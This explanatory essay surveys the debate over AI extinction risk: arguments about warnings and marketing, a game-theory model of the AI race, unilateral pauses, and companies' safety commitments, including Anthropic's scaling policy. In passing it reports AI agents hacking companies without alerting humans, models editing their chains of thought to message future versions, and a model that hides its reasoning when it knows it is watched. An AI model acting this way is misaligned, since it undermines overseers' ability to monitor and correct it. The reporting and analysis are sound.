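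A defender of ordinary engineering can answer that many smaller failures would come before a fatal one, giving people time to stop. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues give a longer version, arguing that a superintelligent system would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, so it would have good reason to keep people alive.

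Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligent system. They doubt people could intervene afterwards, because a system that surpasses humans at planning and persuasion might get its own resources or talk its operators out of switching it off. The engineering argument therefore depends on noticing early failures and acting on them.

In 2026, companies found serious faults and worked on them. But according to Texas Public Radio, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also hacked OpenAI without alerting any human. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described another incident at OpenAI in which models altered their own chains of thought to leave messages for future versions of themselves. A chain of thought is the working memory in which a model reasons before it acts. Engineers read it to check what the model is doing, so a fault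 that makes it less reliable also makes other faults harder to find.

Ng also argues that people should blame the operators for what AI does, as they would blame a person rather than a hammer for a dent in a wall. He suspects that companies would like to say "my rogue AI did it". He is right about responsibility, but blaming operators does little to reduce the danger, because AI that is safe only when nobody makes a mistake isn't safe. Swoboda and colleagues note that anyone can trace almost any technological disaster back to a human mistake.

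### Are the warnings marketing?

Ng also questions the motives behind the warnings. In 2023 he told the Senate forum that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. In New Delhi he said the warnings help companies in three ways: they bring publicity, convince investors that the technology must be very powerful, and lead to regulation that blocks competitors' free models. The investor Steve Eisman made a similar accusation in September 2026, saying that AI companies have nothing to protect them from competition and are "trying to manufacture a crisis" that will lead to regulation.

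Much of the evidence suggests that the warnings are not a company campaign. If they were, companies would encourage employees to repeat them, and employees who did so would tend to benefit. thezvi, a newsletter sympathetic to the warnings, says that the companies discourage current staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to promise silence. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks.

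Ng considers Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which got 150 million views, part of a wave of publicity. Constantin reports that her publication found the posts that followed were imitative rather than coordinated. Concern about AI also predates the products that a publicity campaign would be selling. In 2015, Ng's interviewer noted that Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

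These cases show that many employees are sincere. They are weaker evidence that chief executives are, since an executive could use employees' honest fear without sharing it. However, Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products.

It is also unclear whether the warnings are good for business. In spring 2026 LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives because they benefit from stressing how powerful their products are, according to TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*. By October he was calling their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims could be true if the talk attracts investors and frightens everyone else, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

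The companies' requests to governments fit the charge better, though not perfectly. In a September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei asked for protection from antitrust law, which punishes coordination between competitors (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Huang accused companies that want a slowdown of "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". A cartel would want such protection, but so would companies that sincerely hoped to slow down together.

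Amodei's earlier proposals were much weaker than a plan to crush competitors would require. In January 2026 he warned of several catastrophes, but his first request on loss of control was for transparency laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is far too little from someone who expects powerful AI within one or two years, and says that Anthropic has watered down bills. This record is a reason to doubt that his warnings determine his company's policy, but it looks more like a company avoiding regulation than one trying to impose it on others. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation.

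The people who call the warnings marketing have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to most AI companies, and LeCun is raising money for an alternative to their products. Yampolskiy thinks such conflicts explain much of the scepticism about AI risk, since researchers' careers and share options depend on development continuing. Neither side's interests show whether the risk is real. Marketing may partly explain how executives time and phrase their warnings, but it poorly explains why academics and departing employees believe them.

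### Do the warnings draw attention from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, criticises both the companies and the people who predict catastrophe. She left Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. In June 2023, at the digital rights conference RightsCon, she called talk of existential risk a diversion by the same people who had invested large sums in AI companies. Critics who share her view want more attention to biased software, surveillance and the treatment of workers.

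Some developers similarly argue that the warnings draw attention away from other problems. Ng said in 2017 that hype about evil AI was helping to hide the much more serious problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention. This argument can hold even if extinction is possible. If politicians have time for only one AI law, a law about superintelligence could take the place of one about discrimination.

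Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, some read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

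One result did support Gebru's worry. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

The study measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, whereas Gebru's complaint is about money and political power. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the effects on funding and regulation remain an open question. Swoboda and colleagues looked at some political evidence and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. For example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One author of the Swoboda paper works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development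 in 2023, so a less involved team should check this conclusion.

Since then, present and future harms have become harder to separate. AI agents attacked Hugging Face though no person had directed them at it, so people who care only about harms that have already happened now have a reason to care about loss of control. But the time legislators spend on rogue agents still leaves them less time for biased hiring software.

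### What would slowing down cost?

Opponents of a slowdown say it would delay AI's benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of existential risk were overblown. People who share his optimism expect AI to bring medical advances and higher living standards, so they think a delay could lead to avoidable deaths.

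Andreessen's case against slowing down depends heavily on his belief that the risk is small. Suppose a year's delay meant that 10 million people died whom AI would have saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would only have to believe that a year of extra safety work removes more than an eightieth of it. Someone who accepts Ng's estimate of one in 10 million would reject the delay, because removing the whole risk would save only 800 lives on average.

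In January 2026 Huang argued that the warnings themselves do damage by discouraging the investment that would make AI safer, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*. There was little sign that investors were discouraged, given the capital spending that the large technology companies planned for that year.

The other supposed harm of regulation is that it would slow American research and could let China overtake the United States. Texas Public Radio associates this argument with the "tech right" and names David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as one of its representatives. Some people who accept the risk of extinction also make this argument, but those who dismiss that risk see losing to China as the bigger danger.

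Huang's version is less consistent. If the United States' lead over China is a reason not to slow down, it is also a reason not to sell China advanced chips. But in April 2026 he argued that the United States should let Nvidia sell them there to keep control of the market for AI hardware. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* replies that better chips would help Chinese companies train better models. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and that American models are about seven months ahead.

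If American companies lead Chinese developers by seven months, as estimated, a two-month pause would use up less than a third of that lead, even if Chinese developers continued at full speed. A year-long pause by American companies alone would lose all of it. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger objection to a long unilateral pause than to a short pause or an agreement that includes China.

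### Who has changed their mind?

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, responded to the extinction scenario by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, according to Swoboda and colleagues, he was saying that AI poses an existential risk. He was mainly worried about people using it maliciously, so he may still have thought they could switch off a rogue system.

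Yampolskiy lists the computer scientist Oren Etzioni among the sceptics but notes that Etzioni was an early leader in AI safety. He may have changed his mind, but someone can also study how to make software agents safe without ever expecting them to cause extinction.

Huang's position hardened within weeks. At a conference in late summer 2026, Donald Trump telephoned him on stage and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang did not repeat the word, and he said a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. In September he told CBS the industry should go as fast as it can. He also said it would never release products before they were ready, so he may still want individual companies to stop when they find a fault. He put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%, but that estimate does not cover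 later dates such as 2050.

Professional opinion has probably shifted more than these individuals' views have. In 2009, a panel convened by AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, was sceptical overall about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Fifteen years later, AI Impacts' survey found much more concern. A small panel and a large survey aren't directly comparable. Many of those surveyed also had not yet entered the field in 2009, so much of the shift could come from new researchers rather than sceptics changing their minds.

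## Why do developers who accept the warnings keep building?

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accept that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they are still building it. They and their defenders give three reasons: the benefits outweigh the risk, safety research needs powerful models to study, and someone less careful would build the technology if these companies stopped. An article in Down To Earth calls the third reason perhaps the most important.

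### From founding aims to the extinction statement

Some founders of these companies were worried about AI before their companies had any products. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. All three signed an open letter on research priorities that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015. The letter called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial but did not mention extinction.

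Sam Altman was blunter a month later, writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit intended to benefit humanity as a whole. In 2021, researchers concerned about safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he expected a careful company to lower the risk from the whole industry. Under this strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", the company would publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and its good conduct would attract staff and put pressure on rivals to match it.

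Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, which called reducing the risk "a global priority". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't show how much the belief affects what they do now.

### What are the leaders' own estimates?

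In September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". But a year later he told CNN that a single figure made the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said the chance of something going wrong was "very low" if the industry took the right path and higher if it took the wrong one.

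The other leaders' best-known statements on the risk are older. Hassabis said in July 2025 that it was "definitely non-zero" but would not put a number on it. In January 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", without saying how likely it was. Musk, who founded xAI, said in February 2025 that there was a 20% chance of annihilation.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages have no data behind them and make a guess sound scientific. But Amodei's new answer still depends on unstated probabilities. For example, if the risk is 2% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one, and the two paths are equally likely, the overall risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. Anyone deciding whether to let a company continue needs to know how likely the company is to take the right path, and "very low" doesn't include that probability.

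### A warning to investors

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The phrase was still there when Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Risks took up 93 pages of that prospectus, or 28%. In the draft that Reuters saw, they took up 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 14% of its prospectus to risks.

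Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they weren't told about. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Legal caution alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's section is so much longer than SpaceX's, or why it is so specific. The draft concedes, for example, that models may notice when Anthropic is testing them, which limits how well the company can judge their safety.

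The prospectus also reveals a financial motive for building, which the three usual reasons leave out. Anthropic has to keep its products competitive to pay for computing, whatever its founders believe about extinction. It has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that many of the computing costs are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use, so slow growth could leave the company short of cash.

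### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Such cures are a reason to build advanced AI eventually, but a weaker reason to build it as fast as possible. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models if companies stopped training stronger ones, and that today's models could still transform science and medicine. A pause would therefore delay only the additional benefits of stronger models. The risk also falls on billions of people who have had no say in whether the benefits are worth it.

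### Does safety research need stronger models?

Amodei writes that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. Studying their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. *AI pause will likely backfire* makes a similar point about the years before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and so relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments.

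This argument was strong in 2020 but has weakened as models have improved. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety researchers need time with current models more than they need stronger ones.

Stronger models can also be harder to study. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it. When told that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning.

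How companies use their chips also suggests that safety research isn't the main purpose of building. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Safety staff can't study a model until somebody has trained it, so some of the rest supports their work indirectly, but most of it probably makes models more capable.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

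*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a camp that considers superintelligence inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first. Amodei accepts part of this argument. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans*, he told CNN that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology. He is mainly worried about authoritarian states.

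Decker (2026) gives an economic version of the argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that careful companies have to spend money on monitoring and sometimes delay a model, which they can do only if they have a lead over their rivals and some market power. If they paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

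The value of a lead is hard to determine. Bauschard (*The Race to What*, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the lead has to be in, how large it must be and how long it must last. Amodei himself thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

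Anthropic's strategy also depends on rivals copying its good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of those practices made them choose Anthropic. By his own account, which is plausible, the other companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have cited it.

Rivals may also copy Anthropic's speed. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a Race to the Top. Anthropic could avoid some of this by staying behind the leader, and Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top would still work from there, though less powerfully.

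### The race as a game

A simple game shows why companies might race even if all of them would rather stop. Suppose there are two companies, A and B, and each can race or halt. The whole market is worth 100 points. A company that races alone wins all of it, and otherwise they split it equally. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both halt, 10% if one races and 20% if both do. Each company also values humanity's survival, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Each company's payoff is:

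chance of survival × (value of survival + its share of the market)

| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs if survival is worth 100 | Payoffs if survival is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0% | 150 each | 1,050 each |
| A races, B halts | 10% | A 180, B 90 | A 990, B 900 |
| Both race | 20% | 120 each | 840 each |

If survival is worth 100, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 180 instead of 150 if B halts, and 120 instead of 90 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 120, though both would get 150 by halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first* describes the same problem in practice, where every company may prefer a cautious industry but none wants to be the only cautious company.

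If survival is worth 1,000, A does better by halting whatever B does. This holds whenever survival is worth more than 400, four times the value of the whole market. Leaders who mean what they say about extinction should value survival at far more than that, so with these risks they should halt even if no one else does. They keep building, which suggests they think the risk from their own company is much lower than 10%, or believe that their company makes the world safer. They may also care less about survival than they say, but the game gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

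The answer also changes if a second racer speeds up development. Suppose survival is still worth 100, but two racing companies take so many shortcuts that the chance of catastrophe is 50% instead of 20%. Each company then gets only 75 if both race. If B races, A does better to stay out and get 90, but if B halts, A still does better to race. With these payoffs, joining a race stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe from a two-company race exceeds 40%.

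So far the two companies in the game have been equally careful, an assumption Anthropic disputes. Suppose a careless company is racing alone and its victory would carry a 20% risk. A careful company, whose victory would carry only a 10% risk, then joins with an even chance of winning. The average risk falls to 15%, but if the extra competition adds more than 5 percentage points, joining makes everyone less safe. A company that believes it lowers the risk will race harder the more it cares about survival. The disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is therefore largely about whether greater care reduces the risk more than greater speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

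### Could one company stop alone?

Geoffrey Irving, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who put the chance of extinction at about half, thinks the companies use this dilemma as an excuse. He told Reuters that they are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", according to The Jerusalem Post. SMARTmania reports that he thinks they could stop unilaterally.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a plan in which one frontier company stops its large training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It moves its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

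If A can resume racing, B can no longer keep the 180 points for racing alone. A will soon race too if B does, leaving both near 120, whereas both get 150 if B halts. If a failed pause sets A back 3 points and a successful one gains it 30, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that B follows is above 3 ÷ 33, or about 9%. A longer pause would set A back further, so the chance would need to be higher. Under Irving's plan, A's chips could also earn money from customers during the pause, which would help pay bills like Anthropic's.

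The weak point is verifying that B has halted. Irving argues that a promise to pause if others do may be no easier to get than a pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a milder form of this problem when the company decides whether to resume.

Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites authoritarian states and the benefits of AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. These are better objections to a permanent halt than to a pause of a few months by one company, and he too wants the industry to slow down.

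When Amodei asked for protection from antitrust law, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, replied that companies can slow down without anyone's permission, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Antitrust law is a real obstacle to an agreement between rivals, but it doesn't stop one company from pausing by itself. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before addressing safety.

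Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, Hassabis said "I think so" but added that coordination was hard. Shapira reports in *Special Report* that one of Google DeepMind's policy leads later mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown with a meme, so it isn't clear that Hassabis was stating company policy.

People on both sides also confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one, though an objection to one is not automatically an objection to the other. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary argument in which an opponent keeps answering a proposal for a mutual pause by asking what happens if China races ahead. In the game above, when survival is worth 100, a mutual pause raises each company's payoff from 120 to 150, while a permanent halt by one company lowers that company's payoff to 90.

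### Should campaigners ask careful developers to stop?

People who fear extinction from AI disagree about what companies that share their fear should do. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, criticised a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He says its supporters think worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, even if everyone else carries on.

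Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* describes Alexander's main argument as follows. In many of the scenarios where humanity survives, there is no pause, and it would help to have worried people inside the leading companies. If they all left, the least worried people would build the technology. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a really good plan without a global pause has at least a 90% chance of working.

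Oliver Habryka, who argued with Alexander about this, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. thezvi accepts that much of the hope may lie in scenarios where no pause happens, but doubts that a few more resignations would hurt those chances. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. Decker sides with Alexander, partly because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If Decker is right, a careful company that stops now gives up its lead before it matters most.

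Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. In Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she calls Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining the company. Carlsmith wrote the six-premise argument for existential risk, so his move could illustrate either Alexander's strategy or Elmore's objection to it.

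Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best recent case of somebody quitting and raising the alarm. He left Anthropic on 9 September 2026, and three days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But in the essay he gives two other reasons, the faster pace of AI progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. The essay is also about 3,800 words long, so he may have started it before Coxon left. Coxon had worked on pretraining, so Anthropic lost no alignment research when he quit. When an alignment researcher quits, the company also loses safety work, so Coxon's case is a poor guide for somebody like Neel Nanda, who stays at Google DeepMind to reduce the risk.

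## What have the companies promised, and have they kept the promises?

Developers who accept the warnings and keep building point to their promises as evidence that they are building carefully. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish what they find. They have mostly kept the promises that require little effort or money or help sell their products, but their record on the others is worse. Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready, before it had to act on it.

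### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
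3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
7. support research on risks to society;
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first commitment is the most directly relevant to extinction, because the tests it requires cover a system's ability to act outside human control. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop building anything. The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so it did not cover a new model that was slightly weaker than the best one available. In September the White House changed the rule to compare a new model with the company's own best model instead.

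No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A company got a point for each action that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had taken. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

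OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses of their models | 15 |
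| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies would describe what their models can do even if they hadn't promised to, because customers want to know. Joining a forum requires almost nothing of a company. The promises near the bottom of the table take more money to keep or give outsiders more access.

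The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. The study also gives it as 22.9%, which must be a mistake. Eleven companies got no points on the three questions about weights, and the other five got at most two each, so the average cannot be above 10 of the 48 possible points, or about 21%.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its word. The companies promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other scores are too generous. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, so most of that half got the full score on marking such material without having to do anything. The study also left out press reports and leaks, so what OpenAI's staff said about its pledge of 20% of its compute could not affect the company's score.

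The scores also cannot show that the promises changed any company's behaviour. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its practices already fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the first and included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

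As written, this was much stronger than the 2023 commitments. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it should have stopped.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such a framework by early 2026, including Anthropic. Even if all 12 signed in Seoul, at least four of the original signatories are not on the list. Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months of Anthropic's, so the Seoul promise cannot have prompted the best-known frameworks. It probably had more effect on companies that did not yet have one.

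### How does a safety framework work?

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how a named danger leads to a test and then to a safeguard.

One threshold concerns biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

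Anthropic first runs quick tests of what a model knows about biology. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous in this way, but a pass is harder to interpret because knowing the answers is different from succeeding in a laboratory. Anthropic also supported a long trial of real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

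In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model was the first to trigger these safeguards, after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons.

These safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Under the plans on Anthropic's policy page (2026), a model that needs little computing power scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Vetted users, such as safety testers, can get exemptions. Other measures make the weights harder to steal, for example by requiring more than one person to authorise access.

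Anthropic kept this promise, though it changed the security standard in the same month. It had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the standard must stop, and on 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the change minor, but it shows the weakness of a framework whose author can loosen a requirement just before having to meet it.

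Anthropic's review of the policy's first year found smaller lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and in some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic said these lapses had not made its models meaningfully less safe. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

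### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Besides promising safeguards, the first version of the policy, released in September 2023, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this wording.

Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

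Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general pledge with narrower ones. They apply to models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The table compares the new pledges with the policy just before the change.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until safeguards are ready or the lead is gone |
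| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Close race with at least one careless competitor | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No promise to delay |

A close race with a careless competitor is the most likely of these situations, and probably the most dangerous. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that April that it is free to pause in such a race, and it later chose to delay a model, but it has not promised to pause.

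In the rewrite, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards as a firm commitment, but protecting its model weights from theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. It must also keep a public list of nonbinding safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

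One deleted threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold, leaving only a much higher one. The old policy would soon have become more demanding, but this doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote it to escape the duty, and the company had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

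### Why did Anthropic drop it, and was it right to?

Anthropic argues mainly that if it alone stopped training AI models, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Other worried developers keep building because of the same collective-action problem. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

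Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that American politics had turned towards competition and growth. No company could yet achieve the strongest security Anthropic had in mind, which was meant to protect against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

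If admitting that a model has reached a threshold could force a company to stop, the company also has a reason not to admit it. Removing that consequence might lead it to report more honestly.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded such commitments are worthless. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on publishing risks but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed limit, a company can justify each small step and end up doing something it would once have refused to do.

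Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because a pledge to pause gave Anthropic a stronger reason not to release a dangerous model. An actual pause would also have been stronger evidence that Anthropic believed its own warnings than a report admitting high risk. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they came to think it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and then use the exception. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

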